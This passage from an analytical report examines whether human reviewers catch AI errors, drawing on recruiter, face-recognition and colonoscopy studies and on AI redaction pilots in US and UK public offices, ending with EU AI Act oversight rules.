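The participants were new to debt cases and used the assistant for a few hours. Court attorneys who have handled hundreds of files may be better at noticing a wrong recommendation, but they would also have months to get used to correct ones. Schwartz (2026), a California judge who favours such tools, warns in the column *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* that a court-wide tool can repeat a mistake far more consistently than a single judge would. The researchers tested for one kind of systematic error by changing the defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender, and the assistant's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

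The researchers plan a year-long study in the court. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes up to three years of new funding to pilot and evaluate the assistant and other tools there. If the researchers track how staff respond to the assistant's errors, as well as how many requests staff reject, they could see whether staff check its advice less carefully as they get used to it.

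The trial used only one version of the assistant, so it cannot show what happens as the system improves. GPT-4.1 was already well behind the best models when the paper appeared, and replacing it would probably reduce the assistant's 7.4% error rate. If reviewers kept catching the same share of the assistant's errors and overruling the same share of its correct recommendations, they would introduce more errors than they corrected once its error rate fell below about 6%. The court might still prefer to keep the human check, because a needless rejection usually means a debt buyer has to amend a filing, while a missed defect can lead to someone losing part of their wages.

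## Experiments outside law: better systems, less effort and lost skill

None of the legal experiments followed reviewers for months, and none tested the effect of improving a system that was already good. More direct evidence on effort and skill comes from research on recruiters, face recognition and colonoscopy.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They had to judge whom to interview by mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew which applicants were good enough. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

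Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with a system that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. He told them roughly how accurate their system was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback. His analysis covers the other 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The accuracy and time figures below add his estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI.

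| AI accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | – | 20 |
| 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 |
| 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% system spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with no AI or with the 85% system. Recruiters with the 85% system were not significantly quicker than those with no AI, so the experiment shows that the weaker system increased effort, not that the better one reduced it. Dell'Acqua also counted how often recruiters clicked to reveal parts of an application, and found no significant difference between the two systems.

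The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Recruiters with the weaker system did better on that measure (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). The 85% system made 40% fewer errors than the 75% system without improving the final decisions, but this does not clearly support the strong claim.

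Dell'Acqua does not report a miss rate, but his figures imply one, because a recruiter who rejects a wrong yes-or-no recommendation must be right. They imply that recruiters missed about 5% of the 75% system's errors and 48% of the 85% system's. That difference would strongly support the weak claim, but the 5% is hard to believe. Recruiters who ignored the 75% system completely, and made unrelated mistakes, would still have agreed with it on about 61% of applications, while the reported figure is 53%. Either these recruiters were deliberately disagreeing with the system, or the measure of following advice does not capture quite what it seems to.

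Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters using the 85% system were only about 74% accurate, so the system would have done much better alone. Recruiters must have overridden a correct recommendation on at least one application in ten. He also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the better system as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the other as performing "well" with "some mistakes", so the wording may have influenced the recruiters as much as the percentages did. Collins is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

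The experiment is better known than its evidence warrants. Recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, though the difference could be due to chance. A passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted by Collins, says they made worse ones. In 2026, the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, where Dell'Acqua has been a postdoctoral fellow, still described the work as foundational.

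The more experienced recruiters gained more from the 75% system and less from the perfect one. Dell'Acqua suggests that they were more likely to think for themselves, which helps when the advice is often wrong but hurts when it is always right. This pattern resembles the Glasgow students' overrides of perfect predictions, but the evidence for it comes from comparisons between small subgroups.

### Why an organisation might choose a less reliable system

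Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans set out a theory of this problem in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In their model, an organisation decides whether a person or an AI has the final say, and how much to invest in making the AI reliable. The AI's choices match the organisation's interests more closely than the person's do. The person can discover which option is best, but only through effort that the organisation cannot simply order. In a 2020 Stanford Graduate School of Business article, Athey explains that organisations need new ways to motivate people "where parts of their jobs are done by AI".

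A simplified version shows how effort and reliability interact. Let e be the AI's error rate and h the share of its errors that the person catches. A correct decision is worth b to the person, and catching a share h of the errors costs effort worth ch²/2, so each further improvement in checking is harder than the last. The person's payoff on each item is

b[1 − e(1 − h)] − ch²/2.

It pays to check more carefully until the extra benefit, be, equals the extra cost, ch. The person therefore chooses

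h = (b/c) × e.

If the AI's error rate halves, so does the share of its errors that the person catches. The final error rate is

e(1 − h) = e − (b/c)e².

With b/c = 3, an illustrative value, the results are:

| AI accuracy | Share of AI errors caught | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 6.25% |
| 85% | 45% | 8.25% |
| 95% | 15% | 4.25% |
| 99% | 3% | 0.97% |

An organisation with these figures should prefer the 75% system to the 85% one, even if both cost the same. It should prefer the 95% system to either, although the person checking it does very little.

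Authority affects effort in the same way. If managers act on only half of the person's objections, the benefit of checking halves, and so does h. Athey, Bryan and Gans therefore conclude that an organisation that needs a person's effort is more likely to give that person the final say. It is also more likely to invest less in making the AI reliable, and may even accept a biased one.

In this example, a better system can make the final decisions worse even though the person knows exactly how often the AI is wrong. In Lijo's model, a well-informed checker left the same share of errors however good the system was, down to a threshold. The results differ because of what is assumed about the effort of checking. Whether the strong claim holds for a well-informed reviewer therefore depends on how quickly checking gets harder, which none of the legal experiments measured.

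In Dell'Acqua's own, starker model, the person either follows the AI or makes a fixed effort to learn the right answer for certain, so final accuracy falls at first as the AI improves, then recovers. Both versions leave out people needlessly overriding the AI, which is hard to ignore in his data. An employer who chose the 75% accurate system to keep recruiters alert would have got about 75% of decisions right, compared with 85% from using the 85% accurate system without recruiters.

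### Stricter face recognition leaves harder errors

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. A false match, in which the two photographs show different people, can lead to a wrongful arrest. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer, but those that remain have higher similarity scores. The people in them may not look more alike to a human.

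In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested this with 801 untrained volunteers and four commercial algorithms. About 200 people reviewed pairs from each algorithm. Every volunteer saw nine false matches, three from each of three levels of strictness, and three pairs that showed the same person. The pairs appeared in random order, and the volunteers rated each on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same.

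The stricter settings did leave errors that were harder to detect. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the most permissive level and 21% of those from the strictest, with most of the increase coming between the middle and strictest levels. The miss rate therefore more than doubled, while the detection rate fell from about 91% to 79%. The paper states at one point that detection rates fell by more than half, which its own figures contradict.

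The volunteers did not know which setting had produced a pair and saw no recommendation from the software, so complacency about a stricter algorithm can't explain the difference. The remaining errors were harder. This is good evidence that the weak claim can hold without any loss of attention.

The strong claim fails by a wide margin. Suppose software makes a million comparisons between photographs of different people. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, it produces 1,000 false matches, 900 of them in the most permissive of the three levels. Reviewers who performed as the volunteers did would miss about 77 of those 900. At a rate of one in 100,000, it produces ten false matches, nine of them in the strictest level, and the reviewers would miss about two of those nine. They catch a smaller share of the false matches at the lower rate, but far fewer innocent people are misidentified.

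Edakoth and colleagues deliberately chose four algorithms of comparable accuracy, so their study did not test whether a stronger algorithm's errors are harder to detect than a weaker one's. They cite earlier work in which newer algorithms made human review harder. The four algorithms still differed in how easily people caught their mistakes. At the strictest level, volunteers missed significantly more false matches from two of the algorithms than from the other two, with nearly a twofold difference between the best and worst. The researchers suggest that buyers consider how easily people can catch an algorithm's mistakes as well as its accuracy.

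That advice rests on very few photographs. Each algorithm supplied only three false matches at each level, so one unusually similar pair of faces could make an algorithm seem much worse for human review. Adding volunteers does not solve this, since they all see the same pairs. The comparison between levels is more reliable because it combines the four algorithms and because accuracy fell for all of them between the middle and strictest levels.

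The miss rates might be higher in practice, when reviewers know the software has declared a match, and they may be lower for trained examiners. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, showed people the decisions of a simulated face recognition system. The advice improved their accuracy, but they still did worse than the system would have alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even when it erred only on pairs that people find easy, and they overruled many of its correct decisions. Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, likewise found that automated advice could help people with rare mismatches but also bias them.

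### Did endoscopists lose skill?

The recruiters and face reviewers worked for an hour or less, which is too short for skill to fade. The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors with a higher adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, prevent more cancers.

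*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination, and the clinics used it on only some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each clinic after the change. The nineteen doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before.

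Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

AI may not have caused the fall. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warns that other factors might have influenced the findings. The most obvious is workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different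 kinds of patients. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

The results on days with AI also fit poorly with the skill-loss explanation. The detection rate on those days was 25.3%, lower than the same doctors' 28.4% before they had any AI, although the difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had only come to depend on the software, their detection rate probably would not have fallen while they were using it. A change in patients or workload could have lowered the rate on days with and without AI.

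Budzyń and colleagues argue that changes over time are unlikely to explain the fall because experienced doctors' skills should not change much in a few months. That is also a reason to doubt that these doctors lost skill to AI, since they had an average of 27.6 years of experience and the data include only about 39 AI-assisted examinations per doctor. A change in attention is more plausible. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less actively on a day without AI, and could presumably recover the habit of searching actively faster than a lost skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so any loss probably involved less dangerous growths.

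In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation, "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust the software to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this shift is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. That is reasonable as a policy, but the Polish data do not show that the doctors improved at anything else. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their own study as hypothesis-generating in their published reply.

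A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori was an author of both studies. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the percentages below can be compared within each row but not between countries.

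| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

None of the Norwegian differences between the first and last phases was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. A modest loss is therefore possible, but one as large as the main Polish estimate does not fit the data. These doctors also had much more exposure to AI, about 180 examinations each.

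The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians stopped using it, which might have prompted them to search properly again. The two groups also used different software, and the Norwegian measure excludes small growths, which are easier to miss. Neither study can settle the question, because neither randomly assigned doctors to gain or avoid experience with AI.

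The inexperienced Norwegians are the closest equivalent to new records officers. AI helped them while they had it, but their detection rate afterwards, adjusted for differences between the doctors, was almost the same as before. They had apparently neither lost skill nor learned much from the software. However, three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. All seven had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the results don't show how AI affects people who have never worked without it, the group that worried Bainbridge most.

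The Polish study also shows how a trial could make AI look better than it is. The doctors' detection rate was 28.4% before AI was introduced. Afterwards, it was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it. A comparison of only the two later rates would suggest that AI improved detection, although both were below the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could have inflated the benefits reported in some randomised trials, where doctors working without AI on a given day had used it on other days. A court or agency that wants to know whether software has weakened its staff therefore has to measure their unaided work before introducing it.

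### How far the results apply to legal review

The recruiters' task most resembled legal review, since they read documents and made yes-or-no decisions with a recommendation in front of them. Records officers and court staff do the same work in much larger quantities, and their software may make errors in far fewer than one in seven cases. If the recruiters put in extra effort at 75% accuracy because they saw frequent mistakes, that extra effort should disappear quickly in an office with good software.

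Time pressure probably makes this worse. Dell'Acqua hired recruiters for an hour, which allowed about 80 seconds per application, yet they averaged between 19 and 30 seconds. A records officer with a quota has even less reason to spend time on a recommendation that looks right. The rise in workload that makes the Polish results hard to interpret would also be normal in an office that bought software to clear a backlog. If that office leaks someone's address, the harm to that person is much the same whether the reviewer was complacent or had twice as many files.

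Each of the three tasks outside law had a correct answer that did not depend on the reviewer's opinion. Records could show whether an applicant had passed the maths threshold, two photographs either showed the same person or did not, and a laboratory could examine a growth. By contrast, two FOIA lawyers applying the deliberative process privilege disagreed on about one in six paragraphs. Where the standard is contested, reviewers find it much harder to learn how often the software is wrong, so how hard they work may depend more on its reputation than on its accuracy. They may also feel more confident overriding it, sometimes with good reason.

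Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed medical studies and found that AI improved doctors' performance in narrow detection tasks, such as spotting a growth. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but the doctors' problem was that they made too little use of its good advice. Looking for a home address in a file is closer to detection, and deciding whether a memo is deliberative is closer to diagnosis. The larger danger may therefore be that reviewers become complacent when looking for addresses and needlessly override the AI when judging memos.

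Legal reviewers often have to give reasons, unlike the recruiters and face reviewers in these experiments. A US records officer has to choose an exemption for each redaction, which may make the officer reconsider a doubtful suggestion. But software can propose the exemption too, and the officer does not have to justify leaving a sentence visible. The requirement therefore does little to prevent missed redactions, the legal equivalent of growths that the software has not marked.

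Appeals have the same gap: when a requester wins one, the office learns that its reviewer withheld too much, but it learns of a wrongful release only if someone notices the harm and complains. Appeals may therefore keep reviewers alert to excessive redaction while the reviewers' ability to spot missing redactions declines unnoticed.

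## AI redaction in government offices in 2025 and 2026

Several US agencies use or are testing AI that proposes redactions, and they generally say staff review its suggestions. How well that review works depends partly on how much time staff have for it. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has published enough figures about its pilot to estimate how long a full review would take.

### The HHS pilot

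HHS describes a system that covers nearly every stage of a FOIA request. It accepts records in many formats, identifies duplicates, helps decide which records are relevant, and proposes redactions to protect privacy, trade secrets and other exempt material. HHS has also connected it to agency record systems so FOIA staff can search them directly.

HHS calls the technology "Super Intelligence", or SI. In its Chief FOIA Officer report, last reviewed in May 2026, the department describes an automated review and redaction tool based on a large language model, which seems to be the same pilot. HHS promised in the report that qualified FOIA professionals would test and review everything the AI produced.

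HHS reviews records at two levels. The software speeds up the first, which is supposed to leave analysts more time for difficult judgements at the second. The software gives a reason for every decision and refers to agency guidance. HHS says analysts review and approve all of the software's suggestions.

HHS does not say whether a person still reads the records at the first level. If nobody does, the pilot has removed one of two human readings, and the remaining reader is checking software instead of a colleague's work. New analysts probably learn the exemptions by doing first-level review, so an office that automates it may later struggle to find people who can do second-level review well. Bainbridge foresaw this problem in control rooms.

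The department wants to use the system to publish records before anyone asks for them. In November 2026, HHS (2026) announced Radical Transparency, a searchable website with tens of thousands of government records. Robles (2026) reported in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website* that the department wants a more efficient and responsive FOIA programme. Publishing records this way makes a missed redaction more harmful, because anyone can find an exposed address. A needless redaction may also go unchallenged for longer, because no requester is waiting for the record and ready to appeal.

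### What approving every suggestion would take

In one test, the software processed 13,089 pages from 1,102 documents in 8 hours and 4 minutes. It applied 148,813 redactions, or about 11 per page. The table gives an estimate of how long one person would need to check the results. The reading speed comes from the Glasgow students who had imperfect predictions, and the other figures in the middle column are assumptions.

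| Task | Basis | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every redaction | 5 seconds each | 207 |
| Read every page | 300 words per page, 260 words per minute | 252 |
| Read the software's reason for every redaction | 20 words each, 260 words per minute | 191 |

Approving the redactions and reading the pages would take about 459 hours, or eleven and a half 40-hour weeks, without reading any of the reasons. If HHS gave the job to five analysts for one eight-hour day, they would have about one second per redaction, or 11 seconds per page.

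An analyst can reasonably approve all instances of a repeated item, such as a phone number, at once. If each item appeared ten times on average, the batch would need only about 14,900 decisions, which would take about 21 hours at five seconds each. Removing duplicate records could also reduce the pages to read, but someone would still have to read the remaining pages for passages the software missed.

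Even a full check would probably save time. If an analyst working by hand needs 15 seconds to draw each box and choose an exemption, redacting this batch would take about 872 hours, including the reading. Checking the software's version would take a little over half that time. The saving is substantial but much smaller than HHS implies by comparing the software's single day with the "voluminous reviewer-days" of manual review. HHS does not report how long its analysts spent approving the software's work.

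In a second test, the software processed 44,811 pages in 19 hours and 16 minutes. One person reading at the Glasgow speed would need about 862 hours. HHS says the software worked "with maximum accuracy around the clock" but gives no accuracy figure for this test. The software also reviewed a spreadsheet of 17,457 cells in 2 minutes and 29 seconds, about 117 cells a second. Nobody could approve suggestions that fast, so in a busy office the human check will limit output, and managers will be tempted to shorten it.

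### What the 5% error rate could mean

HHS says the records submitted for its review have so far had an error rate below 5%, which it calls "the highest accuracy standard". It does not say who set the standard or what counts as an error. In the 13,089-page test, a 5% rate could mean any of the following:

| 5% of what? | Total in the batch | Maximum number with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Redactions | 148,813 | about 7,440 |
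| Pages | 13,089 | about 654 |
| Documents | 1,102 | about 55 |

The rows are not equivalent, because a faulty document might contain one wrong redaction or fifty. A rate per redaction would also leave out every passage that should have been redacted but wasn't, because the total would include only redactions that were made.

HHS does not make clear whether the rate applies before or after analysts correct the software's work, though the words "submitted for HHS review" suggest before. If so, the number of errors that reach the public depends on how many the analysts catch. If 5% of the redactions were wrong and analysts missed half of those, about 3,700 wrong redactions would remain.

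HHS is more specific about missed identifiers. It says the software left no names, personal addresses or identifying numbers unredacted in the pages that people checked manually. But it does not say how many pages they checked, who checked them or how the pages were chosen. If the checkers had read 100 random pages and found no missed identifiers, as many as 3% of all pages could still contain one (at 95% confidence), or about 390 pages in this batch. If they had read 1,000 and found none, the limit would be about 39 pages. Both figures assume that the checkers missed nothing.

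HHS also refers to "the pages manually reviewed", which implies that people did not review all of them. This seems to conflict with its statement that analysts approve every suggestion. These may have been only speed tests, and analysts may approve everything in the records HHS releases. In that case, the tests provide no evidence of how well human approval works on a batch this large.

HHS reports no figure for wrongful withholding, and software that blacked out every page would also leave no identifiers visible. HHS's claim that no names were left probably means that the software missed none it should have redacted. Taken literally, the claim would be a little worrying. The public is often entitled to see officials' names, so either the files named only private individuals, such as patients, or the software redacted too much. An agency that checks only for missed identifiers cannot tell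 when its software starts to redact too much.

### What other agencies use

*Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation from September 2026 that named several agencies and their suppliers. According to the Post, employees still review the AI's recommendations, but agencies will gradually use AI for more of their FOIA work. The table combines the Post's findings with descriptions of tools from HHS and FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*.

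| Agency | Tool | Use or status | Stated human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS | "Super Intelligence" pilot | Proposes redactions | Analysts approve all suggestions |
| HHS | FRED, built with an unnamed contractor | In development | Staff review recommendations |
| Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (part of HHS) | Its own pilot | Helps review and redact under Exemptions 4, 6 and 7(C) | FOIA professionals review all output |
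| Department of the Interior | Microsoft tools | In use | Staff review recommendations |
| Department of Justice | Veritone tools | In use | Staff review recommendations |
| Customs and Border Protection (part of Homeland Security) | Google tool | The agency is acquiring it | Staff review recommendations |
| Customs and Border Protection | RelativityOne | Tags documents as relevant or not | None reported |
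| Department of Homeland Security | Unnamed redaction tool | Not yet deployed | None reported |

FRED may be the same system as the "Super Intelligence" pilot, but HHS does not use that name in its account of the pilot. (Exemption 7(C) protects personal privacy in law enforcement records.)

"Staff review recommendations" could mean anything from rereading every page to glancing at a list before approving it. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight include knowledge, attention and the power to reject a suggestion. These descriptions cover at most the power to reject.

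RelativityOne affects the earlier decision about whether a document is relevant. It learns from reviewers' choices and can then tag documents "independently", according to a privacy analysis that the Department of Homeland Security approved in 2024. In its public inventory of AI systems, the department describes the platform only as a knowledge retrieval system. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FedScoop that the inventory omits the capability most likely to trigger a stricter review.

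An error at this stage can be harder to notice than a bad redaction. If the software tags a document as irrelevant and nobody checks, the analyst who decides on redactions may never see it. The requester gets a smaller file, with no redaction mark to show that the document is missing. Software that learns from reviewers can also learn from their careless decisions, a feedback loop that Mitchell and her co-authors described for AI agents.

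Homeland Security has announced that it intends to give the consulting firm Deloitte a contract for customised FOIA software with AI tools. Nearly 40 companies took part in a FOIA technology showcase earlier in the year, and about 85% of them promoted AI features, including redaction. The department does not classify its planned redaction tool as "high-impact", so the tool will not have to meet the stricter risk-management requirements for that category.

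The State Department had kept AI further from the final decision in a 2023 pilot. Blutstein (2023), in *FOIA News*, reproduced a report that the department was using AI to combine similar requests, avoid duplicate work and find records that might answer a request. AI also identified classified and other exempt material in the search results, but the department did not use it for redactions. Reviewers therefore had to mark each redaction themselves, which gave them a reason to read the text closely, whereas an HHS analyst starts with the redaction boxes already drawn.

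### Too many records and too few staff

Agencies have good reasons to want this software. In *FOIA's Future*, Baron and Wilczek (2026) note that the federal backlog roughly tripled, from 71,790 requests in fiscal 2012 to 222,328 in fiscal 2024. In one lawsuit, the Food and Drug Administration argued that it needed 55 years to process a single request. Baron is the lawyer who labelled the Clinton documents used to train MITRE's software, and Wilczek works at MITRE but was writing in a personal capacity.

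The National Archives also holds 634 million White House emails and has opened less than 1% of them to the public. One of the main obstacles is that archivists check them manually for personal and other exempt information. At one minute per email, reading the rest would take about 5,800 years of full-time work, or roughly a year's work for every full-time FOIA employee the government had in fiscal 2024. Under current policy, emails from George W. Bush's presidency that contain personal information will not all be open until 2084.

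Baron and Wilczek conclude that the case for AI in FOIA work is overwhelming. It is hard to disagree when it comes to searching. Baron told NBC News in 2023, in a passage quoted by the University of Maryland, that the problem of searching through millions or billions of records was "simply unsolvable without AI". The argument for redaction is less straightforward, because if people have to read everything the software has redacted, the amount of reading stays the same. To get through hundreds of millions of emails, an agency would have to release most of them without anyone reading them in full.

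Staff cuts have made the problem worse. More than 600 government information specialists, the job category for FOIA staff, have left since the start of the second Trump administration, nearly 100 of them from Homeland Security. That equals about a tenth of the FOIA workforce in fiscal 2024, although the two counts may not cover the same jobs and the number of departures does not subtract new hires. *Is There Anyone Who Can Respond to My FOIA Requests?* (Shaw, 2026) describes bounced emails and broken request portals. Homeland Security received more than a million requests in fiscal 2025, over half the federal total, and its pending requests rose from 221,068 to 245,572.

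Not all of this shortage was unavoidable. The lawyer Kevin Bell, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *FOIA Deserves Sincerity, Not More Bullshit*, notes that HHS eliminated the entire FOIA office at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration each lost most of their FOIA employees too. Bell quotes the White House budget office, which blamed the growth in requests on left-wing activists and said, "we choose to hire ICE officers instead of FOIA processors." (ICE is the immigration enforcement agency.)

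The staff shortage that makes AI attractive also makes it harder to believe that people are checking its work properly. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, told FedScoop that the loss of staff limits how carefully anyone can check the AI's work while under pressure to be efficient. The HHS figures support her concern, since one analyst would need nearly three months to check one day's output thoroughly, and the software could produce another batch the next day.

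### Will agencies withhold more?

Kunkler also argues that automating redactions "almost guarantees" that Homeland Security will withhold too much. She says agencies already redact more than they should, and software trained on their past responses will do the same. This is a risk for any system that learns from old decisions, but "almost guarantees" overstates it. A language model can also work from the text of an exemption and current guidance, and an agency could instruct it to redact less than its staff do, though the agency might not want to.

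Bell argues that FOIA's basic weakness is that agencies administer it themselves. Their staff are loyal to the agency's mission, and their lawyers are trained to protect a client's interests, which rarely include disclosing secrets. Bell is writing about people, but the argument also bears on software, because the same agencies choose the tool, write its instructions and decide which errors to measure. Failing to redact a phone number can cause a scandal, while a needless redaction usually leads to an appeal at most. An agency that responds to those pressures will prefer software that redacts too much, even if nobody intends to hide anything. A FOIA expert at the University of Florida told the Post that AI redaction could give the government "a very powerful tool for secrecy".

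Redacting more would not necessarily reduce the number of missed redactions. Yildirim notes that critics of the government's release of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein complained both of needless redactions and of missed ones that exposed information about victims. She does not attribute these errors to AI, but they show that a single release can contain both kinds, so a low rate of one is no evidence about the rate of the other.

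Delay also keeps records from the public, which is a serious reply to the fear of secrecy. A historian who gets a Bush-era email next year with three needless redactions is better off than one who has to wait until 2084 for a perfect copy. AI might also reduce withholding in ordinary requests by marking individual sentences where analysts now often withhold a whole document. The dispute is therefore largely about what would happen without the software. Imperfect redaction may be a clear gain for records that nobody would otherwise open, but it could easily be a loss for a request that a capable analyst would have handled well within a few weeks.

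In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, Adam Marshall, who has litigated FOIA requests for journalists for more than a decade, proposes rating each use of AI by how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. He considers acknowledging requests, reporting their progress and sorting duplicates low-risk, because AI does these tasks well and mistakes matter little. He considers the decisions at the core of FOIA high-risk. He would also test whether a tool gets more non-exempt information to the public, faster. HHS has published evidence of the software's speed but not of how much more the public gets to see.

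Federal policy does not yet make this distinction. In 2024, a subcommittee on which Marshall served asked the Department of Justice to issue guidance on using AI in FOIA work, but the department had not done so as of September 2026. The White House budget office's 2025 memo on AI requires extra precautions for high-impact uses but does not presume that FOIA processing is one, which Marshall considers a mistake.

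Outsiders may also struggle to find out how the tools work. According to a summary by the Brechner Freedom of Information Project, the legal scholar Ronald Capaldi wants agencies to audit the AI they use for FOIA and explain it publicly. He also wants clearer limits on the trade secrets exemption, so that agencies can't use it to withhold details of procedures that contractors developed. Without such limits, an agency might redact the instructions given to its redaction tool when someone requests them.

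### British public bodies in late 2024

British evidence suggests that many offices lack a good manual process to compare the software with. For *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities* (2025), Yijun Chen sent requests under the UK FOIA to 44 public bodies in October 2024, asking how they redacted documents, whether they used AI and how they trained staff. Thirty of the bodies answered.

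| Type of body | Asked | Answered | Held no information on redaction policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Central government | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Universities | 24 | 17 | 13 |
| Total | 44 | 30 | 15 |

Only one of the 30 was using AI for redaction. It was introducing Smartbox.ai, which looks for personal information and proposes redactions, and a team member then reviews both the documents and the proposals. This is a better description of human review than most US agencies give, because it includes reviewing the document as well as the proposed redactions. But it was still a plan, and the organisation gave no results.

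The survey reflects less badly on government than its headline figures suggest. Thirteen of the 15 bodies without a policy were universities, and all four central government bodies that answered relied on outside guidance, from the Information Commissioner's Office (the UK regulator) or the National Archives. Bodies without a redaction policy may still have standards. The London School of Economics said it applied the exemptions in the law, and Queen Mary University of London said it followed the regulator's guidelines.

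Chen's sample was small and not random, and six of the ten central government bodies did not provide usable answers. The data are also more than two years old, which is a long time for this technology. They therefore cannot show how many British departments use AI now, or that Britain is behind the United States. The OGIS survey of US agencies a few months later is not a fair comparison, because it covered AI in all FOIA processing, not just redaction.

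The findings on training may have dated less. Six of the 30 bodies reported some training, seven said they provided none, and 17 held no information about it. Some of the six offered little specific instruction. The University of Nottingham, for example, had no dedicated redaction training but covered sensitive information in its mandatory courses. Someone who has learned redaction informally from colleagues may do it well, but will find it harder to explain why a software suggestion is wrong. Chen recommends that staff show they can redact documents manually before they start using AI. This would also give new staff unaided practice they might otherwise never get.

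An office without a written standard will have trouble measuring its errors. Bradford District Care, a health trust, told Chen that its staff sometimes missed sensitive information and that different people redacted differently. The Northern Ireland Ambulance Service acknowledged occasional errors despite thorough training, but neither organization gave an error rate. If two employees redact the same letter differently and the office has never decided which version is right, it can't count either version as a mistake or tell whether software would make fewer mistakes.

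The HHS pilot has the same gap, because HHS does not report how often its analysts made errors before they had the software. By the Glasgow estimate, two experienced reviewers would disagree on about 12% of documents. If HHS's 5% figure is a share of documents, judged against one reviewer's decisions, the software may already match that reviewer better than a colleague would. If it is a share of redactions on forms full of phone numbers, careful staff might do much better. The Polish colonoscopy results are a reason to measure unaided work before introducing AI, but agencies that already use these tools may have missed the chance.

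An average error rate, whether for people or software, could also hide who is harmed. Chen cites research that found tools for masking personal information missed names associated with Black people and with Asian and Pacific Islander people more often than other names. An office that checked only a small sample of pages could easily overlook this pattern, particularly if most names in the sample were of kinds the software handles well.

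## Laws that require a human decision, and the case for requiring proof

Agencies that use AI to propose redactions usually promise that a person will review the results. Rules in the EU, the UK and the United States now require a human reviewer for some automated decisions. These rules describe what the reviewer must know and be able to do, but rarely require anyone to measure whether the reviewer catches the software's mistakes.

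### What the rules ask of the reviewer

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements, which apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 14* requires the provider (usually the developer) to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

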